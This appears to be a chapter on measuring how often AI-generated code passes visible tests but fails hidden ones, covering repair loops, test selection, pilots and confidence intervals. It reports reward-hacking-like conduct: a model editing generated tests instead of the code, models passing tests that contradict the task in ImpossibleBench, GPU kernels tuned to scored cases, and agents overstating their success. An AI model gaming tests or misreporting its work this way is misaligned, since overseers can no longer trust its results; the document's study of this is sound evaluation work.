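### How much a failure report gives away

The earlier bound on the number of tests assumes that the set of candidates does not depend on the tests. A repair loop can break this assumption, depending on what information it passes to the generator.

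Suppose a loop allows 15 attempts, stops at the first pass, and otherwise reports only that the program failed. Because every report to the generator is the same, the 15 programs it would write are fixed before the first test runs, given the random choices made during sampling. The bound therefore applies with 15 candidates. For an error rate of 10% and a risk of 5%, it requires about 57 tests, the same as for 15 separate samples.

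Now suppose each failure report can take any of 1,000 forms, because it includes the failing input and the wrong output. The last program can depend on 14 such reports, so the loop could end in about 1,000¹⁴ different programs, and the bound requires roughly 1,000 tests. The bound covers the worst case, so it is the same whether a generator uses the reports to understand the task or only to get past the tests. A generator that uses them to understand the task will do much better than the bound suggests.

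### Program repair before language models

Researchers encountered this problem in automatic program repair, where a tool changes a faulty program until it passes its tests. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues tested two such tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair. GenProg deletes code or inserts code copied from elsewhere in the program, and favours versions that pass more tests. TrpAutoRepair tries single edits at random.

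The study used 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students wrote for an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment text, and a tool generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a reference solution. The researchers repaired programs with one suite and checked the repairs with the other.

Many repaired programs passed the suite used for the repair but failed tests in the other suite. Repairs were better when the suite exercised more of the code, and better with the instructor's tests than with the generated ones. When a program already passed most of its tests, TrpAutoRepair often made it worse.

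The students' own fixes also overfitted, and neither tool did significantly better than the students. The course's grading system showed students only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but they could submit as often as they liked before the deadline.

### Patches that pass a generated test

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect for language models on 449 real issues from Python repositories. A system called Agentless wrote one patch for each issue, and another, e-Otter++, used the same language model to write a test from the issue and the old code. A patch passed if the test failed on the old code and succeeded on the patched code. The researchers then ran the developers' tests for the fix, along with existing tests of behaviour that should not have changed.

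| Model and stage | Patches that pass the generated test | Wrong according to the real tests | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first patch | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repaired patches | 22 | 14 | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o, first patch | 176 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o, repaired patches | 22 | 13 | 59.1% |

Ahmed and colleagues call the last column the overfitting rate, which is the false discovery rate as defined here. It includes patches that fixed the issue but broke something else. Ahmed and colleagues did not try to separate faults in the patches from weaknesses in the generated tests.

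The repaired patches come from a loop of up to 15 rounds that ran whenever the first patch failed. In each round, the model read the error logs, decided whether the patch or the test was at fault, and changed that one. Claude changed only the patch in 18 of its 22 successes and only the test in three, so those three passes reflected no improvement in the code.

One of the repaired patches was for Django, a web framework. Its administration pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. The generated test checked one small dictionary, and the first patch failed it. The revised patch, which passed, converted the value to JSON text and showed the placeholder for an empty field if the conversion raised an error. The developers' test also included a dictionary that JSON cannot represent, and required the page to show it unchanged. The revised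 patch would show the placeholder instead. The quoted part of the issue doesn't mention such values, so a programmer who had read only that part could have made the same choice.

The loop's net benefit was small. Eight of Claude's 22 repaired patches were correct, but one had been correct before the repair, and the loop turned two other correct patches into wrong ones. It therefore solved five more issues overall, but it also added 14 wrong patches to the ones that passed.

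The rise from 21.8% to 63.6% can't all be attributed to the model's access to the test, because the loop ran only on issues where the first attempt had failed, and these are probably harder. In the earlier two-group model, 42% of the programs that first passed on the second attempt were wrong, even though the generator never saw a test.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the test from the model. By default, they gave the model the test and some extra information, such as the line that probably contained the fault. They first removed the test, then also the extra information, telling the model only that the patch had failed.

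| What the model saw | Claude: repaired patches | Claude: wrong | GPT-4o: repaired patches | GPT-4o: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and extra information | 22 | 14 (64%) | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Extra information only | 18 | 13 (72%) | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Only that it failed | 14 | 8 (57%) | 16 | 11 (69%) |

With so few patches, these differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 22 is about 43% to 80%. Hiding the test reduced both the number of patches that passed and the number that were correct, but most of the patches that passed were still wrong.

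Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model can find a way past the test just from knowing that its code failed. A simpler explanation is that a bare failure report gives the model almost nothing to fit its code to, so the loop is close to repeated sampling on hard issues with a weak test. That alone can produce a lot of incorrect code that passes. If so, a better test would help more than hiding the existing one from the model.

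In another run, the loop used the developers' real tests. Claude's patches passed these on 223 issues, and 13 of the patches (5.8%) broke existing behaviour. GPT-4o's patches passed on 194 issues, and 22 (11.3%) broke existing behaviour. These figures aren't comparable with the 21.8% and 33.0%, because using the developers' tests in the loop left no hidden tests of the new behaviour. The run could only detect damage to old behaviour.

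Even with the real tests available, the model failed to solve about half of the issues. Ahmed and colleagues describe the improvement as about 3%, from 229 solved issues to 243, but these totals don't match the 210 in their results table.

Lower test coverage of the changed lines may be a warning sign of overfitting. The generated tests executed 95% of these lines on average in Claude's correct patches and 90% in its overfitted ones. A changed line that no test runs is worth checking, although the difference is too small to identify individual wrong patches.

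### Choosing patches with old and new tests

Tests can also help choose among patches the model has already written. *Agentless* (2024) sampled 40 patches from GPT-4o for each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, then used three steps to select one.

Agentless first ran the repository's tests on the unpatched code and kept those that passed. A model removed any test that a correct fix might break, and Agentless kept the patches that failed the fewest remaining tests. Next, the model wrote up to 40 tests meant to reproduce the issue. Agentless discarded any that did not show the fault on the unpatched code, and used the most common remaining test to filter the patches. Finally, it chose the patch that appeared most often, ignoring differences in comments and formatting.

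| Selection method | Issues solved, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Most common patch | 77 |
| Existing tests, then most common patch | 81 |
| Existing and generated tests, then most common patch | 96 |
| Perfect selection | 126 |

Selecting samples with the existing tests, which mostly check old behaviour, solved only four more issues. Selecting with the generated tests solved another 15, out of the 49 that better selection could have added.

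The generated tests helped even though most of them were faulty. Agentless produced a usable test for 213 issues, but the developers' own fixes passed only 94 of those tests. The others did limited harm partly because Agentless ignored a generated test if every patch failed it. It also first required patches to do well on the existing tests, which removed some wrong patches that a faulty test might have favoured.

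*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises this way of choosing regression tests, which are the tests that check existing behaviour. A model may keep an irrelevant test that rejects a correct patch, or leave out one that would have caught a fault. The survey recommends analysing which tests depend on the changed code instead. On this benchmark, though, the mistakes had little effect. *Agentless* reports in a footnote that using SWE-bench's own list of tests that should still pass would have raised the total from 96 to 98.

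In *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown et al., 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet first wrote a test script that was supposed to fail on the unpatched code. It then wrote a patch and revised both in response to the results. It could keep changing the script because a test that fails on the old code may be broken and fail on any code. Each stage, first the script alone and then the script and patch together, could take up to eight rounds. The system repeated the whole process ten times for each of the 500 human-checked issues in SWE-bench Verified.

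If a model revised a patch until it passed its own test, passing that test is only weak evidence that the patch is correct. CodeMonkeys therefore ran all ten tests on all ten patches and kept the three patches that passed the most. The other nine tests are better evidence because the model didn't use them to write the patch, although they may be based on the same misreading of the issue. In the last step, which resembles S\*, a model wrote more tests to distinguish the three remaining patches and chose one after seeing the results.

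A random patch was correct 45.8% of the time and the chosen patch 57.4%. At least one of the ten patches was correct 69.8% of the time, so selection achieved 48% of the possible improvement over random choice. Selection accounted for about 6% of the cost. Asking a model to choose from all ten patches without running tests did worse than counting passed tests, but asking it to choose from the best three did better.

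The same selection step gained less on patches from five different systems, raising the success rate from 60.9% for a random choice to 66.2%. Perfect selection would have reached 80.8%, so the step achieved 27% of the possible gain. CodeMonkeys did not use the repositories' existing tests. Ehrlich and colleagues mention these tests as another source of evidence, but they might not add much, judging by Agentless, which solved four more issues with them.

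Once each patch had gone through a few rounds of revision, revising it further and sampling more patches gave similar coverage for the same money. If the model wrongly approves its work, though, a new attempt can help where more rounds can't, because it starts from a fresh patch and test.

### Tests in the prompt

A system can also put the tests in the prompt before the model writes its first draft, as contest statements do with their examples. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) measured the effect on the 148 hardest tasks in BigCodeBench. They included none, half or all of the tests in the prompt, and in some runs they told the model not to use them. A program counted as correct if it passed every test, including those the model had not seen.

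| Tests in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Phi-4 | OpenCoder-8B | Ministral-8B | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 23.6% | 17.6% | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| Half | 41.2% | 42.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 39.5% |
| Half, with an instruction not to use them | 40.5% | 39.9% | 31.1% | 27.0% | 37.8% |
| All | 50.7% | 54.7% | 37.8% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| All, with an instruction not to use them | 50.0% | 56.8% | 38.5% | 37.8% | 52.4% |

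In the rows where the models saw half the tests, success rose by 12 to 19 percentage points, even though a program also had to pass the hidden half to count as a success. Seeing some of the tests therefore helped the models pass tests they had not seen. The rows with all the tests don't show whether the programs were better or just fitted to the tests, because no tests were hidden.

These figures don't show how well passing the visible half of the tests predicts passing the rest, because Ben Sghaier and colleagues don't report how many programs passed the visible half and failed the rest. They say they did not observe overfitting to weak test suites, and attribute this to BigCodeBench's unusually precise tests.

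Some of the improvement came from requirements that appear only in the tests. One task asks for data from a URL or a local file. Without the tests, all the models wrote programs that took an ordinary path for a local file. With the tests, they wrote programs that accepted local files only as addresses beginning with `file://`, the form the tests use. These programs passed, but they would fail for a user who supplied an ordinary path. In another task, the exact wording of an error message appeared only in the tests.

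Including a test in the prompt can also introduce a fault. One task requires the program to raise an exception when a dictionary is missing from the input. OpenCoder solved it with half of the tests in the prompt. With all of them, it copied an empty dictionary from one test and used it as the default value, so the program never raised the exception. Across all 854 tests, showing the full set made 213 to 230 more tests pass, depending on the model, but 32 to 49 tests that had previously passed failed.

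Telling models not to use the tests made little difference to success, and Phi-4 got its best result with that instruction. Because asking a model to ignore the tests doesn't work, a team that wants tests the generator hasn't used needs to keep them out of the prompt.

### Do public tests make models overconfident?

Silva and Perera (2026), in *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, argue that public tests do less good than most researchers believe, and can do harm. They compared two systems on 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems. CodeSIM, an earlier system, runs each program on the public tests and accepts it once it passes. If a test fails, the model works through the failing example step by step to find the fault. In DryRUN, their own system, the model plans a solution, invents an input, and works out what the program would do with it, without running the code or being given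 any examples.

| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, examples in the prompt | 40.8% ± 1.9 | 60.4% ± 1.9 |
| Direct answer, no examples | 46.3% ± 4.5 | 62.9% ± 0.7 |
| CodeSIM | 64.2% ± 7.5 | 74.6% ± 1.9 |
| DryRUN | 67.5% ± 2.5 | 69.6% ± 3.1 |

DryRUN scored higher with one model and CodeSIM with the other, but Silva and Perera treat the two as equal because their ranges (standard deviations over three runs) overlap. DryRUN used 30% fewer tokens.

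Removing the examples seemed to help the direct answers slightly, but the researchers had a model add a description of the input and output formats at the same time, and this may have helped too.

Contest statements also usually define the task completely, so the examples mostly repeat them, whereas BigCodeBench's short instructions leave out details that appear only in the tests. This difference probably explains why the tests raised success so much in the BigCodeBench study and not in the contest study.

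Silva and Perera use "overconfidence gap" to describe problems where a program passes the public tests but fails the hidden ones. On the hard problems, CodeSIM had the largest gap of any method, which they see as a sign that it overfits to simple examples. But any system that revises programs until they pass the public tests will turn some programs that fail those tests into programs that fail only the hidden ones, even if it also solves more problems. In the example at the start of this section, the gap grew from 10 tasks to 30 while the number of solved tasks rose from 40 to 50. A larger gap matters to a user who would rather have no program than a wrong one, but it doesn't show that the public tests reduced the number of correct programs.

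Most of DryRUN's gain on the hard problems came from planning, which a system with public tests can also do, so its success doesn't show that working through invented inputs can replace real tests. GPT-5 mini solved 27.9% of these problems directly and 48.6% after planning and two revisions of the plan. Two rounds of invented inputs raised this only to 49.5%, and a final check of the code raised it to 53.2%. With a weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeSIM solved 13 of the 18 easy problems and DryRUN solved 6, partly because the model made syntax errors that running the code would have exposed immediately.

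The experiment also doesn't test public examples as a filter for many samples, because each method submitted a single program. A team could leave the examples out of the prompt and use them only for filtering. A pass would then be better evidence, because the generator wrote the program without them. But the team might lose correct programs if the examples contain requirements that the description leaves out.

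### When the tests contradict the task

When a model is shown a wrong test, its code can pass the test or follow the description, but not both. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models pass such tests. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changed the tests to contradict the description, for example by requiring a function that detects prime numbers to reject 7. One version changed a single expected result, and the other added a second test that conflicted with an existing one. The instructions told the models to follow the description, so every pass violated the instructions and the ideal score was zero.

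When one expected result in the tests was changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. When the SWE-bench tests conflicted with each other, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose instruction to 1% when the prompt asked the model to look for flawed tests and stop if it found one. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, the strict wording helped much less, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Adding an explicit way to stop and ask for human help then lowered GPT-5's rate to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

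Feedback had mixed effects. Allowing several submissions, with reports of the failed tests, raised average success from 80% to 83% on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting ones. Hiding the tests brought success on the conflicting tasks close to zero but also lowered it on the ordinary tasks.

The benchmark leaves no legitimate way to pass, so these rates do not estimate how often models evade correct tests. They are more relevant to repair against generated tests. More than half of Agentless's generated tests rejected the developers' fix. A loop that revises a patch until it passes such a test may reject a correct patch and accept a wrong one. A repair loop should therefore let the model report that a test looks wrong.

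### Programs tuned to the cases that scored them

When a system keeps the best-scoring program, the generator can continue fitting its code to the visible cases after every test has passed. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied this with GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. It used 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography and tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

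In each round, the model revised the current kernel after seeing its speed and correctness on several configurations, such as different problem sizes. The system kept the new kernel only if it scored higher, and any wrong result made the score zero. It then ran the final kernel once on a configuration it had not used during the search.

Fifty-three of the final kernels were at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the visible configurations. Sixteen of them (30%) failed to reproduce that gain on the held-out configuration. Two of the 16 gave wrong results and the other 14 were correct but too slow, so this 30% is not comparable with the shares of wrong programs reported for repository issues.

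Gallego examined each failure and found that in nine cases the model had tuned the kernel to the configurations it was scored on. One of Opus 4.7's kernels had a fast path for a parameter value that all the visible configurations shared. It ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting kernel on those, but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out configuration, which used another value. Three kernels relied on a method that suited only the visible data or sizes. In two cases nothing was wrong with the kernel, because the held-out configuration had already reached the hardware's limit and no program could have run much faster.

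Nobody had asked the models to exploit the scoring. Gallego also proves that, whatever the generator does, if a score is an average over N cases and the search reveals k bits of information about it, the score can overstate true performance by at most an amount that grows roughly with √(k/N). Reporting only whether the new kernel won would reveal one bit per round, but the models in the experiment saw detailed speeds for every configuration, which reveal far more.

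The 30% may also be too low, because three task descriptions accidentally named the held-out configuration. Four kernels that counted as successes contained code written specially for that configuration. Gallego reran those tasks with and without naming the configuration. Without it, the special code disappeared, although the overall success rate stayed about the same. The largest effect was on a GPT-5.5 kernel, whose held-out speed fell from 2.31 times the starting speed to 0.68 times.

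## Estimating the gap on one's own tasks

A team can run a pilot of, for example, 100 tasks with 32 samples per task to estimate how often the programs it selects pass the public tests but fail the hidden ones. Most of the work is automated, and people spend their time mainly on the hidden tests.

### Running a pilot

The team should draw tasks at random from the work it wants the system to do, so that the pilot has the same mix of projects and difficulty. Picking projects first can distort the mix. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) simulated small evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 repositories. Choosing repositories with equal probability, whatever their size, lowered the average score by three to four points.

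Each task then needs held-out tests that are stronger than the public ones and have passed the checks described earlier. If time is short, it is best spent on inputs where the survivors' outputs differ, because at least one program is wrong there unless the task allows several answers. The people writing these tests shouldn't know which program the system chose. Someone should also read a few survivors on tasks where all the outputs agree, since those programs may share a mistake.

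The team should sample from the generator with the same prompt, temperature and number of attempts as in practice. It then runs both sets of tests on every sample, including those that fail the public tests, and records both results.

For each task, let N be the number of samples, c the number that pass the held-out tests, v the number of survivors and g the number of survivors that pass the held-out tests. A random sample succeeds with probability c/N and a random survivor with probability g/v, which is the task's precision. If there are no survivors, selection fails. Coverage is 1 if c is above zero and 0 otherwise. The same records show how selection would do with a smaller number of samples k:

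$$\text{success with } k \text{ samples} = \frac{g}{v}\left(1-\frac{\binom{N-v}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)$$

If 4 of 32 samples pass the public tests and 3 of those 4 are correct, choosing at random among the passing samples yields a correct one 75% of the time with all 32 samples and 53% of the time with a random 8 of them.

The team averages each quantity over the tasks, then calculates the share of the possible gain from those averages. It can't calculate the share for each task first, because that would mean dividing by the possible gain, which is zero when every sample or no sample solves the task.

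### A worked example

Suppose the system submits one program per task, and only if the program passes the public tests. Of 100 tasks, 80 yield such a program, and 64 of those programs pass the held-out tests. Precision is 64 out of 80, or 80%, and the success rate is 64%. The samples themselves show where the other 36 tasks went wrong:

| | At least one correct sample | No correct sample | Total |
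|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen program correct | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Chosen program wrong | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| No survivor | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Coverage is 78%. If a random sample is correct 45% of the time, selection gains 19 of the 33 possible percentage points, or 58%. Better selection could solve 12 more tasks. On two others, the public tests rejected every correct program, so those tests are worth checking. Solving the remaining 22 would require a better generator or more samples.

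Another 100 tasks would give a somewhat different result. One way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions, which SciPy can calculate:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(64, 80).proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")
```

The result is about 70% to 87%. For the success rate of 64 out of 100, the interval is 54% to 73%. Halving the width of either interval takes about four times as many tasks.

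*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a simpler interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that in simulations with 100 questions, these 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails when the average is 0% or 100%. If all 20 programs in a pilot are correct, the simpler interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

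Miller's advice on comparisons is still useful. Suppose a second selection rule solves 58 of the same 100 tasks. Treating the two results as unrelated gives a margin of error of about 14 points for the six-point difference. But if the first rule alone solves eight tasks and the second alone solves two, calculating the difference task by task reduces the margin to about 6 points.

### Why the interval should count tasks

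Suppose each of the 80 tasks has 16 survivors, and 80% of the 1,280 survivors are correct. Treating them as independent results gives an interval of about 78% to 82%. This is far too narrow, because survivors of the same task tend to be right or wrong together. If they always agreed, the 1,280 results would contain no more information than 80 results, one per task.

The *design effect* is the factor by which correlation between results on the same task increases the variance of the average, compared with independent results. With m results per task and a correlation of ρ, it equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For m = 16 and ρ = 0.7, it is 11.5, so the 1,280 verdicts carry as much information as about 111 independent ones, and the margin is 7 points instead of 2. The simplest remedy is to calculate one score per task, such as g/v, and base the interval on those scores.

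Extra samples per question still reduce the variance of the average score, but only up to a point. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question four times instead of once halves the variance. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions are in the set.

Tasks can be related too, for instance if they come from the same repository or template. In Qiu's simulations, 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories gave an estimate only about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random would give. The effect was much larger on a set of mathematics questions with many variants of each template. With ten variants of each of ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time.

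Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results and multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect. If the 80 tasks came from eight repositories, ten from each, and ρ were 0.037, the value Qiu found for SWE-bench, the margin would grow from about 9 points to about 10. The correction worked well for single-sample accuracy but not for coverage. With 16 samples per question, the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% to 85% of the time when the questions came from few templates.

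### Planning sample counts and models with SPLIT

A pilot gives little information about results with much larger numbers of samples. If none of 32 samples solves a task, the true success rate could be zero or as high as 9%, and at 9% a thousand samples would almost certainly include a correct program. Iyengar's SPLIT method addresses this by using the results on all the tasks to estimate how difficulty varies. The estimate for a task with no successes then depends on how common very hard tasks seem to be.

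SPLIT uses a labelled pilot, usually of 32 samples per task, to estimate the spread of each generator's success rates, how much two generators overlap in the tasks they fail, and how often the tests accept correct and wrong programs. It puts these estimates into the success formula for each plan on a list, where a plan is one generator or a mix of two, with as many samples as the budget allows. It then recommends the plan with the highest predicted success.

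Iyengar tested this on 140 CodeContests tasks, with real public tests and three generators (two Llama 3 models and Gemma-7B). SPLIT made its plans from half of the tasks, and Iyengar scored the plans on the other half, repeating this with ten random splits. One unit of budget covers one sample from an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Budget per task | SPLIT's plan | Best plan in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
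| 4 | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| 64 | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| 256 | 15.3% | 16.5% |

On average, SPLIT's plans were 0.62 points below the best plan, and always using the strongest model was 0.94 points below, a difference that was not statistically significant. Splitting samples equally between the models was 2.3 points below the best, and using the model with the most accuracy per unit of cost was 3.7 below. A team with one clearly stronger model may therefore gain little from a planner. However, the strongest model was a poor choice for mathematics problems at small budgets, where a single sample cost more than the whole budget.

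SPLIT can choose a good plan even when its forecasts are wrong, because an error that affects every plan equally doesn't change their order. Its largest forecasting error on these tasks averaged 6 points, about ten times the loss from its choices.

A team that needs the forecast itself may do better with a power law, a simple curve fitted to the pilot's success rates and extended to larger numbers of samples. Iyengar compared the average errors of the two methods, in percentage points:

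| Forecast | SPLIT | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, selection by public tests | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval, selection by the original tests | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| MATH and CodeContests, coverage | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 175 SWE-bench systems, coverage | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench, patch with the highest score from a model | 3.3 | 1.6 |

SPLIT did better than the power law when tests accepted or rejected programs, because wrong programs that pass the tests limit success, while the power law predicts continued growth. Coverage has no such limit, and there the power law was slightly better on MATH and CodeContests and statistically tied with SPLIT on the 175 systems. The power law was clearly better at forecasting the success of the highest-scoring patch, which depends on the few patches with extreme scores. A small pilot contains very few of these patches.

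### Mistakes that distort the estimate

If a team chooses its settings on the held-out tests, those tests no longer measure performance on new tasks. Suppose 20 settings all have a true success rate of 64%. On 100 tasks, chance would move each score by about 5 points. If the scores were independent, the best of the 20 would average about 73%. Scores on the same tasks are usually correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.75, the best score would average about 4.5 points too high. The team would see the error when the winning setting scored lower on new tasks.

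*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect on public leaderboards. Chance had raised the top score on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2%, by an estimated 0.9 points, and estimates across 14 benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To avoid the problem, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeatedly split the evaluation tasks, using one part to weight the candidate settings and the other to score them. A team with a single pilot can more simply choose settings on one set of tasks and report the result on another.

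Reporting the selected program's public-test score is a more basic error. In the worked example, all 80 selected programs pass the public tests, so their public score is 100% no matter how many are wrong. A reader can suspect this mistake when the reported score keeps rising with the number of samples until nearly every task counts as solved.

Pooling easy and hard tasks can give a misleading estimate if the team's real work has a different mix. Suppose half of the 100 tasks are easy and half hard. The system submits programs for 45 of the easy tasks, of which 43 are correct, and for 35 of the hard ones, of which 21 are correct. Precision is 96% on the easy tasks, 60% on the hard ones, and 80% overall. If four fifths of the team's real work is hard, overall precision will drop to about 69%. The team should therefore report the two groups separately, so that a large gap between them is visible,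 and weight them to match its work.

Estimates also go out of date when the model changes. Iyengar tried to forecast the coverage of SWE-bench systems from a pilot of only the oldest ones, and when the pilot was small, every method's forecasts were far too low. A change in the share of samples that pass the public tests is an early sign that an estimate is out of date, but the share can also stay the same while more of the passing samples are wrong. Repeating the pilot takes mostly computing time, since the tasks and held-out tests already exist. If the team uses these to choose between many models, it should replace some of the tasks.

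### Returning no answer

The pilot can also set a threshold for declining to submit a program, or *abstaining*. One signal, described earlier, is the share of samples that pass the public tests. The 80 submissions in the worked example might divide like this:

| Samples that pass the public tests | Tasks | Correct submissions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 50 | 47 | 94% |
| 20% to 50% | 18 | 12 | 67% |
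| Under 20% | 12 | 5 | 42% |

If a correct program gains one point and a wrong one loses four, submitting all 80 scores zero, while submitting only the 50 in the top row scores 35. If a wrong program loses only one point, submitting the top two rows is best, scoring 50 compared with 48 for all 80. This second choice is uncertain because only 12 programs are left out, and the 5 correct among them give an interval of 19% to 68%. The team should check the threshold on tasks that weren't used to set it.

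The generator's own token probabilities are a weaker signal. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 17 uncertainty measures on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They calculated how often each measure gave a random failing program a higher risk score than a random passing one. Guessing would score 50%, and no measure exceeded 70%. On BigCodeBench, 6.5% of CodeLlama's programs passed, but none of the 10% with the highest confidence did. When told they could abstain, the models didn't reliably do so on tasks they got wrong.

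Agents' estimates of their own success aren't reliable either. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate on 100 repository tasks, but the true rate was 35%. Asking agents to find bugs rather than confirm that the patch was correct reduced this overconfidence by up to 15 points.

Comparing the outputs of many samples works better. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 64 samples per task on generated tests and removed tests that made many programs crash or give widely different outputs. One version of their system abstains if no group of programs with matching outputs is large enough. They chose the size threshold using tasks with reliable tests, aiming to keep the chance that three random samples are all wrong below 20%. On MBPP with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B,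 the system had to abstain on about 30% of tasks to meet this limit, while a rule based on token probabilities had to abstain on over 80%.

The limit applies to the average risk over all tasks, with refused tasks counted as zero risk, so if the system refuses 30% of tasks, the average risk on the ones it accepts could be as high as 29%. The guarantee also assumes that new tasks resemble those used to set the threshold. When Zhou and colleagues set thresholds on MBPP and used them on HumanEval, results held up for three of the four models, but for Qwen2.5-Coder the share of refusals that were justified fell from 73% to 41%.

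Samples from one model can also agree on a wrong answer. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, looked at easy LiveCodeBench problems on which at least three of six samples were wrong. On 49% of these problems, at least five of Qwen3-8B's six samples shared the same wrong behaviour. Taking three samples from Qwen3-8B and three from GLM4-9B cut this to 6%. In a larger test with 12 samples per problem and a threshold set to accept 5% of wrong programs, the system accepted 40% of correct programs when all the samples came from Qwen3-8B, and 72% when half came from GLM4-9B. A second model can thus help decide when to abstain even if it adds little coverage.

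### What a published result should state

Researchers who publish a result should report the exact model version, prompt, temperature, number of samples and number of submissions allowed. They should describe the selection rule and say whether the generator saw the public tests or received feedback from them. They should also say where the tasks came from, how many there were, which ones they excluded and which they used to choose settings. Finally, they should report the number of public and held-out tests per task, any overlap between them, and what a manual check of the tests found.

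The results should include single-sample accuracy, success after selection and coverage, all on the same tasks, with confidence intervals that treat tasks or groups of related tasks as the unit. If a system can abstain, the results should also include the share of tasks it answers and its precision on those, because a single combined figure can mislead. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) reports 96.3% on 82 HumanEval tasks for a measure that counts either a correct answer or an abstention as a success, but the system's output included the option to abstain on 72% of them. A system that always answers can have the opposite problem, low precision. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, but only 44% passed the tests.

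A summary of the worked example could read: "We drew 32 samples for each of 100 randomly chosen tasks and submitted at most one program per task. Of the 80 programs submitted, 64 passed held-out tests that we had not used for selection or tuning. Precision was 80% (95% interval 70% to 87%) and the success rate was 64% (54% to 73%). Single-sample accuracy was 45% and coverage was 78%, so selection achieved 58% of the possible gain."
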